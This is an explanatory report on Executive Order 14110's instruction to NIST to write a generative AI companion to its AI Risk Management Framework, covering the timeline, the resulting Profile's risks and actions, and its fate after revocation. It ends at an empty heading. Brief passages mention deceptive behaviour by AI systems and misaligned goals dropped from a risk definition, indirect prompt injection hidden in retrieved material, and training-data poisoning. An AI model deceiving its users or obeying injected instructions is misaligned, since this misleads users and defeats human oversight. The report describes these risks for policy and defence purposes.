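# Executive Order 14110's mandate to NIST for a generative AI companion resource

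## What did the order tell NIST to produce, and with what force?

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". In Section 4.1(a)(i)(A), he directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a generative AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework within 270 days. A volunteer working group that NIST had announced four months earlier was already preparing guidance on generative AI. NIST published the companion, the Generative AI Profile, in July 2024. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

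NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce and has no regulatory powers. Its staff do measurement research, write technical guidance and take part in standards bodies. Companies have no legal obligation to follow that guidance.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. It has four functions. "Govern" covers an organisation's policies, roles and culture, and applies at every stage. "Map" means working out a particular system's context and what could go wrong, "measure" means assessing those risks, and "manage" means deciding what to do about them. Each function is divided into categories and subcategories, which are short statements of outcomes an organisation should reach. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

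The framework is general by design, so NIST also provided for profiles, which apply it to a particular setting, use or technology. *AI RMF Profiles* (2023), a chapter of the framework, gives hiring and fair housing as examples of uses that could have a profile. It also describes cross-sectoral profiles, which cover models or activities used in many industries, and already lists the use of large language models as an example. NIST prescribed no template for profiles.

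The clause about NIST's companion resource was a small part of the order. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), analysts at the Congressional Research Service, which briefs US lawmakers, counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities. Their report, *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, lists 27 requirements in the part on safety and security alone.

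### The wording of the mandate

A sixteen-word clause in the Biden Administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) calls for "developing a companion resource to the AI Risk Management Framework" for generative AI. The rest of the sentence containing that clause sets all the other terms of the duty.

That sentence puts the duty on the Secretary of Commerce, "acting through" the director of NIST. The Commerce secretary had to coordinate with the secretaries of Energy and Homeland Security and the heads of any other agencies the Commerce secretary thought relevant. The order gave neither Energy nor Homeland Security the power to approve or block the document.

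The order listed the companion resource under a broader instruction to establish guidelines and best practices "with the aim of promoting consensus industry standards". A consensus standard is a specification that companies, researchers and other interested parties agree on, usually through a standards body, and then adopt by choice or because a customer or regulator requires it. NIST therefore had to write guidance that could inform such standards, but did not have to write the standards themselves.

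The 270 days ran from the date of the order, 30 October 2023, to 26 July 2024. Harris and Jaikaran give the same deadline, as do researchers at Stanford HAI, an institute that tracked the order line by line.

The order specifies almost nothing else about the resource. The 33 entries of definitions in Section 3, from "agency" to "watermarking", do not include "companion resource", and the mandate contains no list of topics, no length and no instruction to use the profile format. NIST had used the phrase in 2022, when it described its AI RMF Playbook as "a companion resource with supplementary information". The Playbook was an online collection of suggested actions for each outcome in the framework, and NIST planned to keep revising it and never issue a final version. A second website of that kind would have fitted the mandate's wording about as well as a formal publication. NIST used both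 labels for the Profile, which Autio, Schwartz and colleagues describe in their abstract as a "cross-sectoral profile of and companion resource for" the framework.

The mandate also contains no public comment period. Under a general instruction in Section 2 of the order, agencies should take into account, "as feasible", the views of outside groups including industry, academia, civil society and labour unions. The drafters asked for more consultation in other provisions. The next subsection, on testing tools at the Department of Energy, directs the Secretary of Energy to consult private AI laboratories, academics, civil society and third-party evaluators as appropriate, and a later passage on transport research requires a public consultation. Stanford HAI's tracker had a column for consultation requirements and listed none for NIST's guidelines. Any public consultation on the companion would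 be NIST's own choice or would follow from its usual practice.

NIST had to produce the companion resource only once, by 26 July. Biden did not ask NIST to keep it current, although he told the White House budget office to update its guidance on federal AI use "periodically".

"Generative AI" is the only term in the clause that the order defines. It means models that "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data" to produce synthetic images, video, audio, text or other digital content. The definition has no threshold of size or danger, so it covers a small image generator on a laptop as well as the largest chatbot model. The order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model", by contrast, requires at least tens of billions of parameters and a capacity for tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health.

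The definition is also about models, whereas the AI RMF is about systems, meaning whole products in use. Many of a chatbot's risks depend on who uses it and what its developer has built around the model, so a companion limited to models would have missed much of what the framework covers. But NIST had described AI systems in the framework as producing outputs "such as predictions, recommendations, or decisions". That list is open-ended, but essays and synthetic photographs don't fit it easily, which is one reason to think the framework needed a supplement.

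### The tasks that shared the deadline

Section 4.1(a) gave NIST several other jobs with the same 270 days.

| Clause | Task |
| --- | --- |
| 4.1(a)(i)(A) | Develop a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI |
| 4.1(a)(i)(B) | Develop a companion to the Secure Software Development Framework, NIST's guidance on writing secure software, for generative AI and dual-use foundation models |
| 4.1(a)(i)(C) | Launch an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities, especially those that could cause harm, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity |
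| 4.1(a)(ii) | Establish guidelines that enable developers to carry out red-teaming, which is structured testing to find a system's flaws |
| 4.1(a)(ii)(A) | As part of that work, coordinate or develop guidelines on assessing and managing the safety, security and trustworthiness of dual-use foundation models |
| 4.1(a)(ii)(B) | Also as part of it, develop testing environments and help make them available, with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation |

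NIST only had to launch the evaluation initiative by July, but it had to have developed the two companions by then, a difference that mattered for its workload. NIST's *Carrying Out Executive Order 14110* (2024), a one-page summary of the agency's work, also lists tasks that are not in the table: a plan for global engagement on AI standards (due the same day); a memo on synthetic content (due a month earlier); guidelines on differential privacy, a mathematical technique for protecting personal data (due in October 2024); and work on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

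### What force the mandate had

An executive order is an instruction from the president to officials and agencies in the executive branch. Such orders affect private individuals "only indirectly", according to a House committee quoted in *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide for Congress. To have legal effect, an order must rest on the president's constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated, and a later president can generally revoke it.

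The mandate bound the Secretary of Commerce and NIST. It did not require OpenAI, Google or any other developer of generative models to read or follow the companion resource. Section 4.1(a) does not contain the word "voluntary", but nobody seems to have read it as making the guidelines mandatory. *NIST Releases Video on Recent Executive Order* (2023), a notice from the American National Standards Institute, describes the forthcoming guidelines as "a voluntary resource for the AI community".

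Even the government's obligation was weak. Section 13 made the whole order subject to applicable law and "the availability of appropriations", so Biden assigned NIST the work without providing money for it. The same section rules out any right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the United States, its agencies or its officers, so a company or campaign group could not have used the order to sue NIST for missing the deadline. Any pressure to meet it came from within the administration, where a new White House AI Council was responsible for coordinating "timely implementation", and from outsiders such as the Stanford researchers who were publicly tracking progress.

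In Section 4.2(a), by contrast, Biden used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry, to have the Secretary of Commerce require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. On the day of the signing, the Commerce Department described its role as a combination of "reporting requirements and voluntary measures" (NIST, *Department of Commerce to Undertake Key Responsibilities*, 2023). The generative AI companion was clearly one of the voluntary measures and had no link to the required reports. The red-teaming guidelines were closer to a requirement. Under Section 4.2(a), companies had to report how their models performed in red-team tests based on NIST's guidance, so that guidance would have shaped a compulsory report.

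### The statute behind the framework

Congress had already given NIST the job of writing about AI risk before the order, in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. Title 15 of the U.S. Code, *§ 278h–1*, states that within two years the director "shall work to develop, and periodically update" a "voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". NIST released the AI RMF on 26 January 2023, 25 days after the deadline.

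The statute overlaps considerably with the mandate. Its general mission for NIST includes advancing "collaborative frameworks, standards, guidelines" for AI, which is broad enough to cover a supplement on one kind of AI, and the duty to update the framework also supports such work. NIST had started on generative AI guidance through the working group before the order was issued, which shows the overlap in practice. The statute is also more demanding than the mandate in two respects. It imposes a continuing duty to update, and it requires collaboration with private as well as public organisations, while the mandate requires coordination only with other parts of the federal government.

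Congress had also authorised $85.18 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal year 2024, which covered the full 270-day period. But an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money through a separate appropriation.

Biden's order added a fixed date, a named product and two departments to coordinate with. NIST already had the authority to do the work, and Section 13 of the order expressly preserved agencies' existing legal powers. NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* lists the 2020 Act and the order under separate headings, and notes that the order has been rescinded. Revoking the order could end the deadline and the instruction, but not NIST's authority to publish and maintain guidance on generative AI.

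### Why the order needed a generative AI supplement

The order also used the AI RMF in several other places, and some of these provisions came close to making it compulsory. Section 4.3 gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to incorporate the framework, as appropriate, into safety guidelines for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. Agencies with authority over those sectors then had to take steps to mandate the guidelines, or suitable parts of them, through regulation or otherwise. Section 10.1 required the budget office to set minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety, some of them derived from the AI RMF. This did not create a general duty for agencies to use the framework. A bipartisan House bill from Representatives Lieu, Nunn and Beyer would create one, according to FedScoop's *Federal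 agencies would use NIST’s AI guidelines under bipartisan House bill*.

Section 11 made the framework's principles a guide for American work on international AI standards. It also directed the State Department and the US Agency for International Development to incorporate those principles into a handbook on AI in global development.

Because all of these relied on one framework, a gap in its treatment of generative AI would have carried over into them. But the timetable was poorly suited to preventing this, because NIST had until 26 July 2024 to finish the companion, while the budget office's guidance for federal agencies was due on 28 March and the critical infrastructure guidelines on 27 April. The first versions of both documents had to rely on the framework as it stood in January 2023, plus whatever NIST had in draft.

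## How did the order change the working group's unfinished work?

NIST's draft came from its Generative AI Public Working Group, which Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced on 22 June 2023, 130 days before Biden signed the order. Volunteers from the private and public sectors would work together online. In the short term, the group would collect input for a profile on using the AI RMF with generative AI. In the medium term, it would support NIST's work on testing and measurement, including NIST's part in the AI Village at the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference. Its long-term goal was to find ways of using generative AI on problems in areas such as health and climate change. NIST asked volunteers to sign up by 9 July but set no date for finishing the profile.

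Elham Tabassi, who led NIST's work on trustworthy AI, later explained the group's origin in *Tammy Haddad Interview with Elham Tabassi* (Haddad, 2024). After OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, NIST staff asked outside experts whether the new framework needed immediate changes. The experts thought it was still relevant, but they wanted help with risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, which a profile could provide without revising the framework.

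### How far the profile had got before the order

The best evidence is Tabassi's testimony to two House subcommittees on 18 October 2023, 12 days before the order. Tabassi (2023), in *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, put the number of participants at about 1,000 and said that NIST staff led them. They were helping to develop four sets of guidelines:

- verifying and validating generative models before deployment
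- digital content provenance, meaning records of where a piece of content came from and how it has changed
- disclosure of incidents
- governance of generative AI systems

Tabassi described all this as work in progress and mentioned no draft or due date. NIST does not seem to have published any part of a profile before the order, so it is unclear how close the group was to finishing one.

Some draft text was in circulation by the following winter. Le, an individual who answered NIST's request for information about its tasks under the order, submitted an annotated table marked "DRAFT". The table covers nine subcategories of the govern function, from legal compliance to failures in suppliers' systems, with suggested actions and documentation questions for each. It is undated and names no author. One suggested action is to report powerful foundation models "in accordance with the Defense Production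 Act", which Biden had invoked in the order, so somebody probably edited this version after 30 October. The rest could be older. The evidence is thin, but it is consistent with the group being well into the work and still some way from a finished document.

NIST seems to have felt some urgency even without a deadline. Interviewed after the group's launch for TechTarget's *U.S. concern about generative AI risks prompts NIST study*, Tabassi called "doing it fast and doing it right" the biggest challenge. Tabassi wanted a standard way to check models before release, but said the measurement science for it did not yet exist.

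### From working group to publication

NIST chose to build on the group's existing work. It wrote on its web page for the task, *Develop a companion resource to the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, that the group's work on a profile "supports fulfilling this EO assignment". NIST planned to combine that work with responses to a request for information and release the resulting draft for public comment. The group had always provided input to NIST, but now NIST would also draw on those responses, and the work had a fixed deadline.

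NIST announced the request for information on 19 December 2023. It appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, two days later, and the public had until 2 February 2024 to reply. NIST (2023) asked about several of its tasks, including the companion resource, evaluation, red-teaming, synthetic content and international standards. It limited each response to 25 pages, regardless of how many tasks the response covered.

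NIST suggested 13 topics for the companion resource. Many matched the working group's agenda: techniques for validating models, the reliability of watermarks, criteria for defining an incident, and changes organisations should make to their governance. Others went beyond it, covering the professions and skills an organisation needs to govern generative AI, how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility, and harms such as repression and gender-based violence. NIST also encouraged respondents to take the working group's activities into account.

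In a letter on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's website, a group of organisations that said they represented all sectors of the economy asked NIST to extend the reply period by at least 60 days. A 60-day extension would have moved the closing date to 2 April, less than four weeks before NIST released its draft. NIST evidently did not agree, since Tabassi's (2024) slides for a NIST advisory committee, *AI Innovation Lab*, date the close of the request to February.

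The whole calendar, counted from the signing of the order, looks like this:

| Date | Step | Days since the previous step | Days since the order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs the order | – | 0 |
| 21 December 2023 | Request for information appears | 52 | 52 |
| 2 February 2024 | Request closes | 43 | 95 |
| 29 April 2024 | NIST releases the public draft | 87 | 182 |
| 2 June 2024 | Comment period ends | 34 | 216 |
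| 25 July 2024 | NIST's editorial review board approves the Profile | 53 | 269 |
| 26 July 2024 | NIST publishes the Profile | 1 | 270 |

Two-thirds of the time had passed before NIST released a public draft. It released three other drafts written for the order at the same time, on secure software, synthetic content and global standards, and comments on all four were due on the same day. Justia's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, a listing of the agency's notices, gives 7 May as the date of the formal request for comments, so anyone who relied on the Federal Register had 26 days to respond to four documents.

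NIST then had 53 days to read the comments, revise the text and get it through editorial review, and it published the Profile on the last day allowed. A second draft with another 34-day comment period would have left 19 days for everything else, so the deadline largely ruled one out.

Tabassi gave Haddad a favourable account of the deadline's effect. NIST had worked with the group over the summer, and then the order gave the work "more urgency and speed". Tabassi also said that the tasks and timeline in the order had "supercharged" NIST's efforts. This was a senior official speaking in public about the agency's own programme, so it is not neutral evidence, but the calendar supports the point about speed. Whether the group would have produced a profile by mid-2024 without the order is impossible to know.

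### Who wrote the text

By April 2024 the group had "more than 2,500 members", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New Actions to Implement President Biden's Executive Order*. Its membership had more than doubled since Tabassi's testimony, but the count does not show how many members contributed.

A much smaller team wrote the Profile. NIST published it as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), reusing the framework's title with a new subtitle. NIST credited the working group with comments and contributions, then named eight "NIST staff and guest researchers": Tabassi, Reva Schwartz, Kamie Roberts, Martin Stanley, Jesse Dunietz, Chloe Autio, Patrick Hall and Shomik Jain. NIST's publication page lists the same eight as authors, so the Profile is cited as Autio and colleagues. Some of the wording may have come from volunteers,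 because NIST had invited members to help develop the profile, but NIST staff led the group and NIST's editorial board approved the final text.

Several of the eight had other large jobs at the time. Roberts was managing all of NIST's work under the order, according to *A USAISI Workshop*, Tabassi and Taylor's slides from a November 2023 meeting. By June 2024 Schwartz was also leading another project team, which included Hall and Jain. Tabassi was both NIST's chief AI adviser and chief technology officer of the US AI Safety Institute, a new NIST body for testing advanced models.

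### The four topics

NIST explains in the Profile's introduction that the working group focused on four "primary considerations": governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure, so the suggested actions "primarily address these considerations". Tabassi had described the same topics to Congress before the order, so the document's scope dates from the volunteer phase.

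NIST did not widen that scope after October 2023, although its request for information covered a broader range of subjects. It left further subcategories, risks and actions to future revisions, and the only reason it gave was the group's focus. Only 182 days passed between the order and the draft, and keeping the existing topics was clearly quicker than starting new ones, which would have required finding volunteers and evidence for each.

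The group's medium-term work on testing overlapped with tasks that the order had given NIST separately, and much of it moved to the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST began to set up in November 2023. The consortium's members are organisations that sign a common research agreement with NIST, whereas individuals could join the working group by filling in a form. Tabassi and Taylor described the consortium's approach as "driven from experiences with" the working group. By June 2024 the consortium had more than 280 members and its own groups on capability evaluations, red-teaming and risk management for generative AI. Neither NIST's tasks under the order nor the consortium's groups covered the working group's long-term goal of finding beneficial uses.

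### How the pace compared with the AI RMF's

NIST had taken much longer over the framework itself, which also had a legal deadline. It issued a request for information on 29 July 2021 and later extended the closing date to 15 September. According to NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021), the agency then held a workshop in October and published a concept paper on 13 December. A law firm's summary, *NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework*, dates the first full draft to 17 March 2022. NIST held a second workshop at the end of that month. It released another draft on 18 August, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NIST Releases Second Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), and discussed it at a third workshop in October. It published the final version on 26 January 2023.

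The framework took 546 days from the request for information to publication, about 2.5 times as long as the Profile's 218. From first public draft to publication, it took 315 days, about 3.6 times as long as the Profile's 88. NIST published two full drafts of the framework for comment and only one of the Profile.

The comparison makes the Profile's development look somewhat faster than it was. NIST's staff could organize the Profile's suggested actions under existing functions and subcategories, which the framework's developers had had to work out. The working group had also been running since June 2023, and the Profile was finished 400 days after the group was announced. Even so, NIST met Biden's deadline for the Profile with fewer rounds of consultation than the framework had, after missing Congress's deadline for the framework.

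### Doubts about NIST's capacity

In the winter of 2023–24, many people doubted that NIST could do everything the order asked. Government Executive's *Can NIST get it all done?* put the agency's staff at about 3,400 and its annual budget at just over $1.6 billion. Those figures cover all of its work, including physics, manufacturing and cybersecurity. NIST's 2024 budget request sought a $20 million increase for emerging technologies, including $5 million for AI research. Heather West of the law firm Venable expected that "the resource constraints will become very clear at some point".

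Industry sources told Axios in January 2024 that NIST had the heaviest load of any agency under the order. It also had a maintenance backlog of nearly $900 million. Senators had asked for $10 million to set up the AI Safety Institute, which Carl Holshouser of the industry group TechNet called "inadequate". Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists blamed the White House science office and Congress for years of neglecting the agency. Axios also quoted Chloe Autio, then described as a policy consultant and six months later the Profile's first-named author, on how hard it was to get Silicon Valley engineers to work for the government.

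On 14 December 2023, six leaders of the House science committee and its subcommittees, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director about the AI Safety Institute and the outside research it planned to fund. They thought much AI safety research was self-referential and lacked proper expert criticism, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office. They wanted NIST to award the money openly and on scientific merit, and warned that the work "should not be rushed at the expense of doing it right". They wrote that good tests of trustworthiness for successive language models could take years to develop.

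None of these people was talking specifically about the Profile. The lawmakers' point about time applies mainly to new tests and benchmarks, which need original research. NIST could write the Profile largely from existing practice and expert opinion, so 270 days was more realistic for it. The Profile still needed staff, and Tabassi told Haddad in May 2024 that the number of people and the hours in the day were the real limits. NIST used public comments and the consortium to get more outside help.

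NIST met the deadline. On 26 July 2024 it published final versions of the Profile, the secure software companion and the plan for global standards, according to its *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The working group's head start must have helped with the Profile, but it can't fully explain why NIST was on time, because the software companion was also ready and had never been one of the group's goals. That same day, NIST released only a first draft of its guidance on the misuse of dual-use foundation models.

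## Did what NIST published meet the order's terms?

NIST mostly met the order's terms. The order called for a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI by 26 July 2024, and NIST published the Profile that day. The Profile's second footnote cites Section 4.1(a)(i)(A) as the instruction NIST was following. But the mandate was so loosely worded that almost any serious document would have satisfied it. A more informative question is how much of generative AI, and how much of the framework, the Profile covers.

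### How the Profile works

The Profile describes 12 risks, lists suggested actions in tables, and covers the working group's four topics in an appendix. The risks are CBRN information or capabilities (help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons); confabulation (confidently stated falsehoods, often called hallucinations); dangerous, violent or hateful content; data privacy; environmental impacts; harmful bias or homogenization; human-AI configuration (for example, people relying too much on a system or becoming emotionally attached to it); information integrity (mainly misinformation and disinformation); information security; intellectual property; obscene, degrading or abusive content; and value chain and component integration (problems with data, models and software from outside suppliers).

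The tables contain 212 suggested actions: 58 for govern, 39 for map, 72 for measure and 43 for manage. NIST encourages organisations to keep using the original framework and its Playbook, so the Profile supplements the general guidance.

Confabulation is an example of a risk that leads to an action. A language model predicts the next word or part of a word from patterns in its training data, and NIST explains that this can produce false text as well as true text. The model may also invent citations, which can make a wrong answer look trustworthy.

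One of the actions for this risk is MS-2.5-003. "MS" stands for measure, "2.5" is the subcategory for demonstrating that a system is valid and reliable, and "003" is the third action in that table. The action is to "review and verify sources and citations" in a system's outputs, both in testing before deployment and in later monitoring. Confabulation is the only risk listed for it. A line at the foot of the table lists the kinds of work the whole subcategory involves: domain expertise, and testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

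A law firm with a research chatbot could carry out this action by having lawyers look up every case the chatbot cites when answering a set of test questions, then checking samples of real answers after launch. NIST does not specify how many answers to check or how many invented cases would be too many, so the firm has to decide based on its own tolerance for risk.

An action can address more than one risk. MS-2.5-001, which is to avoid judging a system from "narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments", has tags for both confabulation and human-AI configuration. In all, NIST tagged 18 actions with confabulation.

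### What changed between April and July

When NIST released the draft in April, the U.S. Department of Commerce said it covered 13 risks and more than 400 actions, but the draft seems to have listed only 12 risks. Holistic AI's *NIST AI RMF Generative AI Use Case Profiles*, a compliance company's summary of the draft, reproduces 12 risks with their definitions, and the law firm Hunton also counted 12. The department's figure was probably a mistake, rather than a sign that NIST dropped a category of risk before July. The number of actions did fall, from more than 400 to 212.

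NIST did rename some risks and redraw their boundaries:

| Draft name | Final name | Main change to the definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CBRN Information | CBRN Information or Capabilities | Adds help with designing weapons |
| Dangerous or Violent Recommendations | Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Adds hateful and stereotyping content |
| Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization | Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Loses toxic speech, adds discrimination and the amplification of existing biases |
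| Environmental | Environmental Impacts | Adds the resources used in operating models, as well as in training them |
| Human-AI Configuration | Human-AI Configuration | Loses misaligned goals, deceptive behaviour by AI systems, and misuse by people |
| Intellectual Property | Intellectual Property | Adds a reference to fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying |

Most of these changes look like sensible tidying. Hate speech, for instance, fits better with violent content than with statistical bias. The change to human-AI configuration was more substantial. The draft definition that Holistic AI reproduces includes "misalignment or misspecification of goals" and "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems". Neither is in the final definition, and a system pursuing the wrong goal is no longer part of any risk's definition. NIST moved misuse by people into its general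 discussion of the sources of risk. It still discusses deception briefly under confabulation, with the example of a chatbot that falsely claims to be human.

NIST also softened at least one action. In the draft, it told organisations to "disclose use of GAI [generative AI] to end users". In the final version, it asks them to "consider disclosing" that use in relevant contexts, taking into account the purpose, the audience and the size of the risk (MP-5.1-003). This is more practical for a company with generative features in dozens of minor products, but users can be less sure that they will find out.

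The draft labelled some recommendations "foundational", meaning that organisations should treat them as basic tasks. The final list is half as long, but NIST dropped the label, so the list gives less indication of where to start.

The final text has small signs of hurried editing. A footnote still uses the draft name "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations". Another passage refers readers to tables in Appendix B, which is the list of references. One action has the tag "Civil Rights violations", which is not among the 12 risks. These errors do not affect the substance, and one might expect them when an agency has 53 days to revise a long document.

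### What commenters asked for

NIST's list of comments on the draft Profile has 82 entries, 62 of them dated 2 June, the last day of the comment period. OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon commented, as did music industry associations, fair housing groups, Queer in AI, and the attorneys general of Tennessee and 13 other states. Several organisations that work on risks from advanced AI also commented, including METR, Apollo Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

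BSA, a software trade association, asked NIST to "enable full legal use of data to train AI systems", including copyrighted works (BSA, 2024). The final Profile is compatible with that position because it ties copyright risk to uses that are not fair use. But NIST also describes the law as unsettled and does not endorse any particular kind of training, so BSA got at most part of what it wanted. Other commenters may have asked for similar wording.

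PSC (2024), an association of government contractors, wanted new terms in the glossary and closer alignment with M-24-10, the White House budget office's memo on federal use of AI. NIST postponed the glossary, promising to develop one and host it online. It did not mention the memo in the risk descriptions or the action tables, although contractors selling AI to federal agencies would have had to deal with both the memo and NIST's document.

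Some of the feedback was favourable. In *Comments of Public Knowledge*, written for a consumer advocacy group, Garcia (2024) strongly supported the "consensus-driven, open, transparent" way NIST was developing its guidance. Hugging Face (2024), a company that hosts open AI models, praised the draft as extensive and suggested improvements risk by risk.

The clearest sign of the comments in the final text is a footnote where NIST reports that some commenters objected to "hallucination" and "fabrication" because these words attribute human characteristics to software. NIST's preferred term, "confabulation", comes from the study of human memory disorders, so it does little to address their objection.

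Otherwise, NIST did not explain in the Profile which comments led to which changes. Readers therefore cannot tell from the published text whether anyone asked for misalignment to be removed or whether NIST's staff decided on their own that it did not belong under human-AI configuration.

### The Profile against the order's wording

The Profile easily meets the requirement for a companion to the AI RMF, since it lists every action under one of the framework's subcategories. Coordination with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security is harder to check because the Profile's acknowledgments name neither department, though they may well have reviewed drafts without NIST recording it.

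The order also called for guidelines that would promote consensus industry standards, and some of the actions are specific enough to contribute to such standards. GV-4.3-002, for example, suggests minimum contents for an incident report, including the system's identity, the date, a description and the people affected. A standards committee could start from that list, but GV-3.2-005 would be much less useful to it because it only recommends "threat modeling to anticipate potential risks".

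NIST departed most clearly from the order's wording in how it used the term "generative AI". The Profile's first footnote quotes the order's definition and acknowledges that not all generative AI comes from foundation models, but then uses the term to refer "generally" to generative foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. The order's definition also covers a small model that a furniture company trains only on its own catalogue photographs. Much of the Profile would still be useful to that company, but NIST wrote it mainly with foundation models in mind. The Profile is broader than the order's definition in another respect, because it covers complete systems and their users as well as models.

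The Profile is also incomplete as a supplement to the AI RMF. It gives actions for 49 of the framework's 72 subcategories. The other 23 include those on executives' responsibility for decisions about risk, processes for human oversight, and whether a system's development or deployment should proceed. Organisations still have the framework's general advice on these subjects, and some actions elsewhere in the Profile overlap with them, such as GV-1.3-007, which calls for a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk.

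The tables clearly reflect the working group's focus. NIST tagged 73 actions, about a third of the total, with information integrity, and only four with the environmental tag. More than 30 actions mention provenance, including some where it does not obviously belong. For example, the subcategory on protecting human subjects in evaluations begins with an action on "statistical biases related to GAI content provenance".

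None of these omissions breaks the mandate, since a document with gaps can still be a companion.

### Whether the limits were justified

NIST restricted the Profile to risks with "an existing empirical evidence base" and excluded "speculative risks" that might arise in more advanced systems. It noted that the science of measuring AI and its safety was immature, that some risks were unknown and so hard to evaluate, and that future updates could add more risks.

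There is a good case for basing the advice on observed failures. Such advice is easier to test, and organisations with small compliance teams can act on it immediately. An agency that depends on voluntary adoption also has reason to avoid claims that companies could dismiss as conjecture, and NIST had only 270 days. *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order* (Miller, 2024) described the four April drafts as "substantial but incremental", and a companion to an existing framework could reasonably be incremental.

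The case against starts from NIST's own definition of risk, which combines the probability of an event with the magnitude of its consequences. Under that definition, an event that is unlikely or hard to estimate can still be a serious risk if the harm would be large enough. A lack of evidence makes the probability uncertain, but it doesn't justify leaving the event out.

NIST also did not apply its rule consistently. The description of CBRN risks begins with what generative AI may do "in the future", and NIST cites research finding that language models gave would-be attackers little more help than a search engine. It acknowledges that some of the capabilities it described were beyond existing tools, but it kept the category and recommended monitoring, which seems right given the stakes. The same reasoning would have supported a short entry on misaligned goals, with an action to watch for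 them. Some general precautions do apply to future systems. GV-1.3-003 calls for a test plan before an organisation develops highly capable models, and MS-3.2-001 calls for a process to identify emergent risks, but organisations get little help in deciding what to look for.

The Profile has a more practical gap in its coverage of AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with limited supervision. Agents have become much more common since 2024. The phrase "autonomous agents" appears once in the 212 actions, in a list of security threats under MS-2.7-001. Several other actions are relevant to agents, such as examining how a system interacts with external networks, documenting the effects of third-party plugins, and setting criteria for switching a system off. The Profile also explains indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material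 that a system is likely to retrieve. This is a major problem for agents that read email or web pages.

No action deals with the agent's own powers, for example by limiting the accounts and tools it can use or by requiring a person's approval before it makes a payment or deletes a file. Such advice would have fit naturally under the framework's subcategory on human oversight, but that is one of the 23 that NIST left out. The omission was understandable in July 2024, but it matters more now, and users have to fill the gap from other guidance. Some of that may come from NIST itself. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft on AI and cybersecurity, though it is a profile of a different NIST framework and not a revision of this one.

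The Profile is also hard to use as a checklist. One action, GV-4.2-001, is to establish terms of use, which a lawyer could draft in a day or two. Another, MP-3.4-003, calls for certification programmes in managing generative AI risks, which could take years to set up. NIST presents each as a single action and does not rank them. It warns that actions for developers may not suit deployers, but it lists the relevant kinds of work only for each subcategory, so readers have to work out which individual actions apply to them.

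Others have built tools to bridge this gap. Patrick Hall, one of the Profile's authors, maintains *Generative AI Risk Management Resources*, an online collection aligned with the April draft and meant to help organisations write technical standards and procedures. In March 2026 the Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* matched the Profile to a catalogue of security and privacy controls. These projects suggest that practitioners find the Profile worth using but first need to translate it into standards, procedures or controls.

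### The other tasks due the same day

NIST finalised the secure software companion, SP 800-218A, on 26 July, so it had completed both companion documents required by this part of the order. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*, the companion extends NIST's advice on secure coding to cover an AI-specific risk, that malicious training data can compromise a model. It recommends analysing training data for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering.

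The AI Safety Institute's guidance on the misuse of dual-use foundation models was less advanced. NIST released it on the day of the deadline as an initial public draft, with seven approaches to preventing misuse, and took comments until 9 September. The order had given NIST 270 days to establish guidelines, so a draft still open for comment 45 days later met that instruction only in part. The draft covered some of the most serious dangers, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, and NIST did not have a year-old working group to draw on in developing it.

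NIST responded to the clause on testing environments by releasing Dioptra, free software for measuring how much different attacks reduce a model's performance. The Profile recommends Dioptra by name in MS-2.3-004.

For the evaluation task, NIST had started NIST GenAI, a programme of tests for generative models, in April. The U.S. Department of Commerce described it as part of the response to the order. Its pilot studied how human-produced content differs from synthetic content, which is useful for provenance but has little to do with the cybersecurity and biosecurity capabilities the order listed as examples.

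## What became of the Profile after the order was revoked?

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, 178 days after NIST published the Profile. The revocation ended the instruction to develop a companion resource, but NIST had already carried it out, and Biden had never asked for updates. The Profile was not withdrawn by the revocation, because NIST's authority to issue guidance on AI comes from Congress. It still cites the revoked order as the reason NIST wrote it.

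The Profile lost some potential influence because agencies no longer had to work towards mandating parts of the order's critical infrastructure guidelines, later versions of which could have drawn on the Profile.

### The review of actions under the old order

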